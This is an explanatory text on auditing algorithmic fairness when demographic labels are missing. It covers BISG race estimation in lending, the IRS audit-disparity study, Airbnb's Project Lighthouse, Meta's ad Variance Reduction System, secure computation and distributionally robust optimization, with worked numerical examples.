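In 2018 Congress passed a resolution against the CFPB's bulletin on car lending, and the president signed it on 21 May. According to a notice that the CFPB later attached to its *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2014), the bulletin no longer has any force, but ECOA and Regulation B did not change. The resolution therefore did not outlaw BISG. The CFPB's rule of April 2026 has a larger effect on cases like Ally's, which rested on disparate impact.

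### Likeliest race or weighted probabilities?

Even perfectly accurate probabilities can produce a wrong gap. Take an invented lender with 1,000 applicants in each of two neighbourhoods. In Northside 80% of the applicants are Black, in Southside 20%, and the rest are White. An analyst who knows only these percentages can estimate the approval gap in several ways:

- **Likeliest race:** count everyone in Northside as Black and everyone in Southside as White.
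- **Weighting:** count each Northside applicant as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a White one, and the reverse in Southside.
- **Regression slope:** measure how approval rates change between a probability of 0.2 and one of 0.8, then extend that line from 0 to 1.

The results depend on why approval rates differ:

| How the lender decides | True gap | Likeliest race | Weighting | Regression slope |
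|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 50% in Northside and 70% in Southside, whatever the applicant's race | 12 points | 20 | 12 | 33 |
| Approves 50% of Black and 70% of White applicants in both places | 20 points | 12 | 7 | 20 |

Weighting people by their estimated race probabilities gives the exact disparity when only the neighbourhood matters to the outcome, and the regression slope gives it when only race matters. Assigning each person their most likely race overestimates the disparity in the first case and underestimates it in the second.

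Chen, Kallus and colleagues derived the error of the weighted estimate in 2019, and Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, build on a closely related result. For two groups, it is

weighted gap = true gap − E[ Cov(Y, B | Z) ] / Var(B)

where Y is 1 for an approval, B is 1 for a Black applicant, and Z is the information behind the estimate, such as name and address. The covariance measures whether race is still related to approval among people with the same Z. When the lender decides by race, it is −0.032 in both neighbourhoods, and Var(B) is 0.25. With the gap written as the Black rate minus the White rate, the weighted estimate is −0.20 + 0.128 = −0.072, or about 7 points.

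Weighting therefore understates the gap when a lender treats neighbours differently because of race, which is the most clearly illegal case. It overstates the gap if Black applicants do better than White applicants with similar names and addresses. An analyst cannot calculate the covariance from the lender's data because it depends on the missing labels.

### Tax audits by an agency that does not record race

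The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select audits. Elzayn and colleagues, a team from several universities, the IRS and the Treasury, examined whether the agency still audited Black taxpayers more often. They analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits, and estimated race by adding first names to BISG.

The team used the weighting estimate as a lower limit on the gap in audit rates and the regression slope as an upper limit. The true gap lies between them if two conditions hold on average. The first is that, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The second is that, among taxpayers of the same race, it audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. Treasury economists tested both conditions by matching about 2.5 million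 taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that both held.

By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The upper estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Results for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

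This evidence is stronger than most findings based on BISG because the researchers could check their assumptions against recorded race. North Carolina's voters may not represent the whole country, but voter records from six other states gave similar results.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, more often than other claimants. This difference accounts for at least 70% of the gap. Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of the audits concerning the credit, according to Fortune (2024). Black taxpayers are also more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other taxpayers, which explains about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' main breakdown.

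To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit, using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. Selecting claimants for overclaimed credits, as the main IRS programme does, led to Black claimants being audited more often than others, while selecting for the largest total of unpaid tax led to them being audited less often. The claimants who owed the most had often hidden business income, and they were disproportionately non-Black. Auditing them would recover more money, but each audit would cost more. The gap was also larger than differences in overclaiming could explain, possibly because the available data, such as records of where children live, predict errors less well for Black families.

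The team released its first results in January 2023. That May, IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's initial findings also pointed to a disparity. In September, Werfel (2023) told Congress that internal work had validated the general findings. He said the IRS would substantially reduce its audits by mail of the EITC and similar credits, and had changed how its risk scores treated information about where children live. The Treasury Department (2024) published an advisory subcommittee's letter saying that the IRS had also begun adjusting how many cases it took from some groups of returns. It had previously taken a fixed number, even when later returns in the group were less worth auditing.

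It is less clear what has happened to the racial gap since then. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of staff. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits still focus overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. This suggests that low-income claimants remain exposed to audits, but it does not measure differences by race.

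### Reporting a range instead of a single gap

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2021) make no assumptions about how race relates to the outcome. They combine a main dataset, which contains decisions and proxies such as surnames, with a second dataset that links the same proxies to race. They calculate the smallest and largest racial gaps consistent with both datasets.

In the invented example, suppose the lender approves 540 people in Northside and 660 in Southside. Northside has 800 Black and 200 White applicants, so at least 340 of its approvals, and possibly all 540, went to Black applicants. In Southside, between 0 and 200 approvals went to Black applicants. Overall, the lender approved between 340 and 740 of the 1,000 Black applicants, a rate of 34% to 74%. The other approvals went to White applicants, so their rate lies between 46% and 86%. The White approval rate could therefore be as much as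 52 points higher than the Black rate or as much as 28 points lower.

Better proxies give a much narrower range. If Northside's applicants were 99% Black and Southside's 1%, the same approvals would imply a gap of 10 to 14 points in favour of White applicants. BISG rarely separates people that well. Elzayn and colleagues found that these bounds were too wide to show which group the IRS audited more. Their own narrower range depends on the two conditions they checked with voter records.

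The census-based bounds of Ramineni and colleagues use the same idea. A bank's customers may differ from the population in the census, so the researchers introduced mismatches in 24 of every 25 simulated pairs of datasets. The errors in their estimates of the impact ratio had a spread of 0.41, which is too large to reliably distinguish the four-fifths benchmark from equality.

### Estimating a group's share without labelling each person well

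Sometimes an analyst needs only a group's share of a list, such as the share of women among the candidates a recruiter sees. Counting predicted labels is unreliable even with a fairly good classifier. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates belong to a minority, and a classifier correctly labels 80% of them but also assigns 10% of the others to the minority. It will count 80 + 90 = 170 people, or 17% instead of 10%.

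Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, start from a standard correction:

share = (counted share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here that gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, the correct share. The formula assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on the new list as on the labelled data used to measure them. Search results violate this assumption because a search for nurses returns people who differ from the average user. The researchers therefore run the same search on a separate pool of labelled people and measure the error rates there. On a public test collection for fair search, their method outperformed earlier ones. The method still requires labels for some people, and those who volunteer them may differ from those who do not.

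### Training with labels that may be wrong

Developers can also use estimated labels to constrain training. The simplest approach is to make the model satisfy a parity criterion for the estimated groups and hope that it also holds for the real ones. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves that if an estimated group satisfies the criterion, the true group can miss it by at most γ, the total variation distance between the two. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups' distributions assign to any set of cases.

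When the true group and the labelled group are the same size, γ is no larger than the share of the true group with wrong labels. If 15% of Black applicants have wrong labels, a model that seems to approve Black applicants at the overall rate could actually approve them at 15 points below it. The guarantee would be much weaker with BISG and an 80% cut-off. In the CFPB's test, that cut-off missed 61% of Black applicants and made the group less than half its true size, so this limit on γ would not apply.

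Wang, Guo and colleagues propose two safer methods. The first requires the model to satisfy the criterion for every group within distance γ of the estimated group. This can be too cautious, because some of those groups could not exist. The second uses the constraints of Kallus, Mao and Zhou, and requires the model to satisfy the criterion under every way of assigning people to groups that fits the known error rates.

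If the information about label errors is correct, any model that meets these requirements also satisfies the criterion for the true groups. The first method needs a valid upper limit on γ for each group. The second needs the probability of each true group given each estimated one, which a developer can learn from a small sample with both kinds of label. A sample of mortgage applicants might give the wrong error rates for car buyers, and the guarantee would then not hold. There may also be no useful model that meets the requirements, especially when the proxies are as weak as in the invented example. In two case studies, both methods satisfied the criteria for the true groups on average, while the simple approach did not.

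### What an audit with estimated labels should report

The lending audit by Coots and colleagues used BISG probabilities as weights. The researchers repeated the analysis using each borrower's most likely race and found similar patterns. This check is useful, but both versions depend on the same estimates. If loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other borrowers with similar names and addresses, weighting would understate the difference. The researchers also considered whether the lender had deliberately accepted lower returns from Black borrowers, but its records showed that its average target returns for them were among the highest.

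Tomar proposes nine items that an audit with incomplete labels should disclose. These include the methods the auditor compared, the effects on combined groups such as Black women, and a baseline for interpreting each figure. For example, when a method narrowed a gap by race or sex, it worsened a result for combined groups in 69.9% of cases. The baseline for that figure is 55.0%, which is how often two runs of ordinary training that differed only in their random seed met the same definition.

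An auditor who has only estimates of race should also state how the gap was calculated, how many people the audit excluded because their names or addresses did not match, and how the probabilities compare with self-reported race in a similar population. The tax study provides most of this information. Two estimates of the gap that rest on different assumptions are more informative than one, even if they differ widely.

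### Does inferring race avoid the law on asking?

BISG avoids Regulation B's ban on asking borrowers their race because it estimates race from names and addresses. In 2014 the CFPB noted that federal bank examiners could use proxies when they had no direct evidence of race. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that regulators also expected lenders to test their own lending this way. But the firm pointed out that the CFPB had not explained how to choose "similarly situated" borrowers for comparison, and better estimates of race cannot determine which borrowers to compare.

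The ban on deciding by race, however, also covers estimated race. A lender that raised an applicant's interest rate because BISG estimated a 94% probability that the applicant was Black would be treating that person differently because of race, even if the estimate was wrong. Using estimated labels to constrain training raises the same dispute as using recorded ones. EU law distinguishes less between asking for someone's ethnicity and inferring it, because after C-184/20 an estimate of ethnicity is probably special category data.

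Estimating race from surnames and addresses also removes the choice that applicants have in a lender's self-test, where they can refuse to answer. In the tax study, Treasury economists carried out the steps that required identifiable information and gave the other researchers only anonymized results. This protected taxpayers' privacy within the project, although the taxpayers had not agreed to have their race estimated.

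## Companies that keep labels away from their models: Airbnb and Meta

Airbnb and Meta keep people's identities separate from their demographic labels, much as the tax study did. Both companies designed their systems so that no person or model acting on the results receives an individual's name together with their race. Airbnb has an outside partner label guests by race to measure who manages to book a stay. Meta uses estimated labels to adjust who sees housing advertisements.

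### Obstacles that remain where collection is lawful

The law is only part of the reason companies lack labels. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at 10 large companies and surveyed 267 more practitioners. Of those who answered the question, 70% said that tools for auditing without individual demographics would be very or extremely useful. Some teams had tried using demographic figures for whole schools or regions and given up. One interviewee noted that a team may know a school's demographics but not whether only its gifted pupils use the product. A hiring team had built a tool to guess sex and ethnicity from names and IP addresses, but found it buggy and decided against using it.

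For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organizations, most of them in the US. Nearly all described getting access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Most had data on gender and age, but few had data on race unless they worked in hiring, health care or finance.

Few participants thought that the GDPR ruled out collecting sensitive data, but their companies often avoided it anyway. Privacy teams wanted to know why each new item was necessary, which is hard to explain before a test has found anything. Lawyers also worried that if a test found a gap and the company had no plan to close it, the company would have created evidence for a lawsuit. One participant in finance described an optional survey with a very low response rate. A clearer explanation of the survey's purpose might have raised it, but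 better data could also have increased the company's liability.

Users were suspicious too. When a social media company asked whether they would share more about themselves, the consensus was no, because they feared the platform would use the answers to decide what not to show them. A few practitioners were also unsure that their employers would keep the data from being used for other purposes. A product manager in hiring complained that the official categories had six boxes for race and two for gender, but finer categories soon produce groups too small to analyse. For example, five attributes with four options each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

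Health care was an exception, because staff often need demographic data for treatment. One team found that its model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for people who spoke English as a second language. The team traced part of the problem to a lack of information in Spanish, which the hospital could fix without changing the model.

Both studies recruited partly through personal contacts, so they probably over-represent people who care about fairness. They also predate the EU's Article 4a. But Andrus and colleagues heard about separate compliance teams in finance, and Black and colleagues found similar teams among US lenders in 2026.

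### How Project Lighthouse separates names from bookings

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020, after guests complained that hosts turned them away because of their race. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the project measures perceived race, the race an observer would assign to a guest, because a host who discriminates acts on that impression. An outsider's guess is therefore a more suitable label here than in a lender's self-test. In preliminary research, Airbnb found BISG too inaccurate for this purpose.

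The process has six steps:

1. An Airbnb data scientist counts each US guest's accepted and rejected booking requests.
2. A program groups guests with similar counts, averages the counts within each group and removes outliers. It replaces account numbers with random codes and does not keep the link between them.
3. The program puts the codes, first names and profile photos in a second file, which it encrypts so that only an outside research partner can open it.
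4. People at the partner, not an algorithm, assign a perceived race to each name and photo. They return the codes and labels.
5. Airbnb uses the codes to join the labels to the grouped counts, changes a few labels as a further protection, and then deletes the codes.
6. Airbnb's anti-discrimination team calculates the gap from the remaining data, which the system deletes after 30 days.

The partner sees names and photos but not booking outcomes. The Airbnb team sees outcomes and perceived race but not names.

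Basu and colleagues illustrate the grouping with five guests:

| Guest | Accepted | Rejected | Record after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 accepted, 1 rejected |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 accepted, 1 rejected |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | Removed |

Without grouping, an Airbnb employee could look up the only guest with 11 acceptances and one rejection and learn that guest's perceived race. After grouping, every record matches at least one other. This property is called k-anonymity, where k is the minimum number of matching records, here two. It doesn't hide perceived race if guests 1 and 2 both have the label "white", because the employee can then learn each guest's label without knowing which record is whose. The program therefore changes one of the two labels at random, so that each group contains at least two different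 labels.

These protections make the measurements less accurate. Basu and colleagues simulated experiments with 400,000 booking requests in which a change to the website narrowed the gap by one percentage point. The average estimate was 0.97 points with groups of at least five and 0.89 with groups of at least 100. They chose a minimum group size of five. The smallest change that Airbnb could reliably detect grew by up to 20%, but Airbnb could offset this by running experiments longer.

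Re-identification remains possible. An employee of the partner could match profile photos to photos elsewhere on the internet, a threat that Basu and colleagues rated as highly likely. An Airbnb insider could also alter the program to save the link between codes and accounts, which would expose the label of everyone in the dataset, but they thought this unlikely. Grouping records prevents anyone from being certain of a guest's label, but still allows an informed guess. If four of five matching records have the label "white", someone who knows that a guest is among them can guess that the guest's label is "white" with about 80% confidence. The researchers reply that anyone targeting a few guests could look at their photos instead, and that the aim is to prevent targeting on a large scale.

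### The booking gap in 2021 and 2023

In 2021, Airbnb guests perceived to be Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived to be white. The figures came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests, according to Fortune's *airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022). By 2023 the rates had risen to 94.8% and 96.2%, according to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024).

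The gap between Black and white guests nearly halved, from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023, but the relative difference in failure rates shrank less. Black guests' attempts failed 46% more often than white guests' in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%) and 37% more often in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%).

Airbnb credits several changes that applied to guests of every race. It made more guests eligible for Instant Book, which confirms a stay without the host's approval, and made pending requests more prominent so that hosts left fewer unanswered. Lighthouse had also shown that guests perceived to be Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, which help guests get bookings, so Airbnb made it easier for people to receive a review when someone else had booked the stay.

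Airbnb uses the labels only for measurement, which is legally the safest use. But the results don't establish that hosts discriminate less. Instant Book removes the host's decision, so the success rate could have risen even if hosts rejected Black guests' requests as often as before. The published figures also don't separate the effects of the individual changes. Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024), a web page still online in September 2026, describes Lighthouse as still in use.

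### Meta's system for housing advertisements

Meta uses estimated labels more directly. Even if an advertiser chooses a neutral audience for a rental flat, Meta's algorithm may show the advertisement mostly to one group because it predicts that people in that group will click on it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recounts that the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act over such skews. In the 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

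The system compares two distributions. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the advertisements that Meta showed over the past 30 days to people who fit the advertiser's criteria. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of this particular advertisement, where an impression is one showing to one person. The settlement's measure of the difference is

variance = ½ × Σ over all groups of | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

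"Variance" here means the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the makeup of the eligible audience, not the usual statistical variance. If the eligible audience is half men and half women but men receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta measures and reduces impression variance. Users state their own gender. A separate tool estimates race by applying BISG to the surnames and ZIP codes of people who have seen the advertisement. Once it has a full batch of impressions, the tool adds random noise to each group's count and passes on only these noisy totals.

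When the advertisement next competes for a place on someone's screen, a model called the controller receives two inputs. One states which groups have so far had too few impressions and which have had too many. The other is a numerical summary of the user's activity, which excludes gender and race. If the controller expects that showing the advertisement to this user would narrow the gap, it raises the bid:

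total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

Meta's controller can raise a bid, lower it or leave it alone. Meta trained it by rewarding impressions that went to under-served groups and penalizing those that went to over-served groups, using noisy totals for whole batches. In a two-week trial, the version that could both raise and lower bids cut the share of housing advertisements with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race.

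*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* objects that if the system achieves its goal, it has the same effect as using gender and race directly. Lipton and colleagues made the same argument about hiring models. Meta's design is therefore easier to defend as a way to protect privacy than as an answer to a charge of disparate treatment.

### Compliance targets and an independent test

The settlement sets targets for the share of housing advertisements that must stay below a given variance. For those with at least 1,000 impressions, they are:

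| Maximum variance | Gender | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.7% of advertisements | 81.0% of advertisements |
| 5% | 84.5% | 61.0% |

An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checks Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies with noise already added. The firm has no access to the internal data and runs no advertisements of its own.

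Imana and colleagues tested Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) by buying 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as golf and hair care, and declaring one of each pair as a housing advertisement so that VRS would apply. In the 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance always exceeded 10% without VRS. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 pairs and below 5% in 15. The test is partly circular, because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios and estimated them from the average results with VRS. But they got almost the same ratios from the numbers of Black and white users whom Meta had matched to the target list.

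Alongside this improvement, VRS reduced the average number of people an advertisement reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-care advertisement, both groups being compared saw less of it, an outcome known as levelling down.

Imana and colleagues then tried splitting the budget equally among four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This usually reached more people in every group than VRS did with the same money. But this method selects each recipient by race and gender, which VRS was designed to avoid. Meta could offer it to other advertisers only by sorting its users by estimated race.

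The settlement's measure also has loopholes. It counts impressions rather than people, so showing a job advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance. The targets give every advertisement the same weight. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not report that Meta has done it.

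Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit, apparently in a weaker form. The hair-care advertisement went to Black users 43–44% of the time when the researchers declared it a housing advertisement, 55–60% when they declared it an employment or credit advertisement, and 60–65% without VRS. This comparison used only one advertisement. In mid-2025 the system was still operating for housing, and Meta had announced plans to add insurance and other financial products that year.

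### Giving the labels to a third party

Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed a more general design in 2017. As Andrus and colleagues summarize it, a third party that people trust more than the company would collect the labels and analyze fairness. In the simplest version, applicants give their race to the third party under a code number. The company sends the third party the codes and its decisions, and gets back only the approval rate for each group. The company never sees a label, but the third party sees both labels and decisions.

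Totals can reveal a person's label if the company can request any totals it likes. For example, it could ask how many of 100 applicants are Black, then ask again with one person removed from the list. If the answer falls from 31 to 30, the person removed is Black. The third party can refuse such requests, limit how many the company can make, or add noise to the answers.

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse also hides the booking outcomes from the outside partner. Meta's VRS separates the data less, because Meta itself estimates race and the outside reviewer only checks the totals. Imana and colleagues question what the added noise protects, since anyone who knows a user's surname and ZIP code can use BISG to estimate that user's race.

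### Computing with labels that nobody can read

A company may not find an organization that everyone trusts with the labels. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem with secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their data.

A simple way to do this is to split each label into random parts. Suppose a lender has approved three applicants and wants to know how many are Black. Each applicant's device writes 1 for yes or 0 for no, and picks two numbers below 1,000 that add up to the label once any thousands are dropped. It sends one number to the lender and the other to a regulator:

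| Applicant | Label | Sent to the lender | Sent to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 412 | 589 |
| 2 | 0 | 87 | 913 |
| 3 | 1 | 650 | 351 |
| Total, without thousands | 2 | 149 | 853 |

Each number looks random on its own, so neither the lender nor the regulator can tell who is Black. Each adds up its own column, and they exchange only the totals. The totals, 149 and 853, add up to 1,002, which leaves 2 once the thousand is dropped. Repeating the calculation for all applicants gives the approval rate.

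Counting needs only addition, but training a model also needs multiplication, which requires the parties to exchange more scrambled messages and makes the computation much slower. According to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, the methods in *Blind Justice* can check a model, train a fair one or verify a model's decisions without requiring people to reveal their attributes or the company to disclose its model.

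The guarantee holds only if the lender and the regulator do not pool their numbers, since pooling would reveal every label. It covers only the computation, so applicants can still give false answers. The practitioners whom Holstein and colleagues interviewed expected that much of the difficulty would be convincing policymakers that encryption was secure and worth the risk of a leak.

Even if the labels were encrypted, Regulation B would probably stop a US car lender from asking for them outside a self-test, and training a model with them would raise the same legal dispute as training with visible labels.

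### Small groups, noise and consent

Noise affects small groups most. VRS relies on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result. Timmaraju and colleagues give the standard deviation of the noise in each count as

σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where Δ is the most that one record can change the count, here 1. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy and more noise. Meta has not published its values, but ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 would make σ about 9.7. After ten batches of 100 impressions, the noise in a group's total would have a standard deviation of √10 × 9.7, or about 31. That is 6% of the count for a group with 500 impressions but 61% for a group with 50. After 100 batches the figures would fall to 2% and 19%, so the problem is worst for small advertisements.

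Combining small groups reduces the noise but hides differences between them. VRS puts everyone who is not Black, Hispanic or white into one category, so it could not detect an advertisement that reached Chinese Americans and missed Native Americans.

Neither Project Lighthouse nor VRS asks people to state their race. One practitioner told Andrus and colleagues that inferring race without fully informed consent was not acceptable, whatever the purpose. Others thought that estimates for whole groups, such as the share of women in a dataset, would resolve some of the concern. Airbnb has a better case than Meta for not relying on people's own answers, because guests' answers would not reveal what a host perceives. Airbnb should still tell guests that a stranger will judge their race from a photo.

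Andrus and colleagues also worry about who, once a third party holds the labels, will decide which groups to compare and what to do about a gap. A contractor that only returns figures has little power to change the product, and the company may treat fairness as someone else's responsibility.

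## Distributionally robust optimization: protecting every group above a minimum size

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model without demographic labels, whereas methods that only hide the labels from the model still require somebody to collect or estimate them. The developer chooses the size of the smallest group to protect, such as 10% of users, and DRO limits the average loss of every group at least that large, whoever belongs to it.

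Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) first used DRO in this way in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They had in mind services such as speech recognition, where overall accuracy is high but people with minority accents get much worse results. The company usually doesn't know which users those are.

### How a badly served group shrinks

Ordinary training neglects small groups, and Hashimoto and colleagues add that people often stop using a service that fails them. They then disappear from the data that the company uses to train the next version. The researchers model this feedback as

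n_k(t+1) = n_k(t) × ν(L_k(t)) + b_k

where n_k(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, L_k(t) is the group's average loss, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that level of loss, and b_k is the number who join each round.

The service with an overall error rate of 7% makes errors for 5% of its 900 majority users and 25% of its 100 minority users. Suppose everyone who gets an error leaves, so that ν(L) = 1 − L, and that 90 majority and 10 minority users join each round. After one round, the service has 900 × 0.95 + 90 = 945 majority users and 100 × 0.75 + 10 = 85 minority users, so the minority's share drops from 10% to 8.3%. If the error rates never changed, each group would settle at b_k / L_k users, which is 1,800 for the majority and 40 for the minority, and the minority's share would be 2.2%. Retraining on so few minority users would probably raise their error rate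 and reduce their share further.

Groups that start out equal can still become unequal. Suppose half the users have the value −1 and half have +1. The model gives everyone the same number, and a user's loss is the squared distance from it. The fair answer is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. But if one group happens to be 1% above its balanced size and the other 1% below, ordinary training moves the answer 0.01 toward the larger group's value. With ν(L) = e^(−L), more of the larger group then stays, and its surplus at first grows by a factor of about 3/e, or 1.10, each round.

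In the paper's main example, two groups of equal size each form a cluster of points, and the model must separate two classes with a straight line. One line works well for both groups, but the best line for one group classifies only half of the other group correctly. Ordinary training starts near the shared line. By chance, one group then ends up with slightly fewer users, so the next model fits the other group slightly better. After 500 rounds, the smaller group supplies almost none of the data.

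Later simulations produced similar results. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) also assumed that groups shrink as their loss rises, and found the largest gaps between groups when repeated training included no fairness measure. This assumption suits services that people can easily leave, but it fits tax audits poorly because taxpayers cannot opt out of them.

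### From a minimum share to a guarantee

DRO replaces the average loss with the worst average loss over a set of reweighted versions of the data. A reweighting Q gives each example a weight w, and the weights average 1. An example with a weight of 3 counts three times. Hashimoto and colleagues measure how far Q departs from the original data P by the chi-squared divergence:

D(Q, P) = E[ (w − 1)² ]

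The DRO loss of a model is then

L_DRO = max over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r of E[ w × loss ]

where the radius r limits how extreme the reweighting can be.

To see why this protects groups, take one that makes up a share α of the data, with α no larger than one half. Give its members the weight 1/α and everyone else the weight 0. The weighted average loss is now exactly the group's own average loss. No weight differs from 1 by more than 1/α − 1, so the divergence is at most (1/α − 1)². If the developer sets

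r = (1/α − 1)²

the maximum in the DRO loss covers this reweighting, and the group's average loss cannot exceed L_DRO. The same argument works for every larger group, including groups that nobody has thought of. For α = 10%, the radius is 9² = 81.

This radius is larger than necessary. In the reweighting for a 10% group, a tenth of the examples have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0, so the divergence is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. A radius of 9 would therefore cover every group of at least 10%. In general, the divergence for a group that makes up a fraction α of the examples is 1/α − 1.

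Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that a group's share stays above α in later rounds if the DRO loss is low enough in each round. Suppose the minority makes up 10% of newcomers, no group keeps more than 95% of its users per round, and the minority must not fall below 5% of users. With ν(L) = 1 − L, the DRO loss must stay at or below 10%. A company would find this hard to check because it doesn't know the minority's share of newcomers or how each group reacts to errors.

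### How the training works

Searching over all possible reweightings directly would be slow. An equivalent formula, called the dual, replaces the search with a single threshold η:

L_DRO = min over η of { C × √( E[ max(loss − η, 0)² ] ) + η }

The constant C depends on the radius. Training follows these steps:

1. Choose the minimum share α, which fixes C.
2. Pick a threshold η.
3. Train the model to minimize the average of max(loss − η, 0)².
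4. Calculate the bound C × √(…) + η for the trained model.
5. Repeat with other thresholds and keep the model with the lowest bound.

With a threshold η of 0.8, examples with losses of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1.44. Training ignores the first example and concentrates on the third. For simple models whose loss is convex, meaning that every local minimum is a global one, a binary search finds the best threshold. For neural networks, developers can treat the threshold as a setting to tune.

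The published constant appears to contain a small mistake. Hashimoto and colleagues give C = √(1 + 2(1/α − 1)²), which is about 12.8 for α = 10%. They took the dual from *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018), which defines the divergence with an extra factor of one half, as ½ E[(w − 1)²]. Under that definition, the constant for a radius ρ is √(1 + 2ρ). At α = 10%, the radius is (1/α − 1)² = 81 without the half and 40.5 with it, so the constant should be √(1 + 81), or about 9.1. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses the half consistently and gets this value. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeats the constant from Hashimoto and colleagues.

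The guarantee still holds despite the mistake, since a larger constant only raises the upper limit. The mistake makes the method more cautious, as if the developer had chosen a radius of 162. The constant isn't used in step 3, so it affects the choice of threshold but not the model that training produces for a given threshold.

### What the guarantee says about a 7% error rate

Suppose a model makes 70 errors on 1,000 users, and its developer wants to limit the error rate of every group of at least 100 users. All 70 errors could fall on one group of 100, so the total guarantees only that no such group has an error rate above 70%.

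The DRO limit is higher. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the worst reweighting moves as much weight as the radius allows from correct answers to errors. For an overall error rate p, this gives

limit = p + √( r × p × (1 − p) )

or 100% if the formula exceeds that.

| Method | Highest possible error rate for a group of at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Simple counting | 70% |
| DRO with a radius of 9 | 84% |
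| DRO with the published radius of 81 | 100% |

The published radius gives a bound above 100%, so it guarantees nothing about the minority's error rate, which is actually 25%. The radius gives a useful limit only when the overall error rate is below about 1.2%.

More seriously, the formula depends only on the overall error rate, so a model with error rates of 5% and 25% gets the same DRO loss as a model with 7% for both groups. More generally, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for yes-or-no errors, one model has a lower DRO loss than another exactly when it has a lower ordinary error rate, until the DRO loss reaches its maximum. A developer who used DRO loss to choose between models would therefore choose the most accurate one overall.

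In practice, developers train with a smoother loss that also reflects how confident the model was. DRO can help in this setting, but Hu and colleagues show that the benefit is limited. For two-class problems, any solution DRO training reaches is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss that penalizes large mistakes more. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, DRO can make the same decisions as ordinary training.

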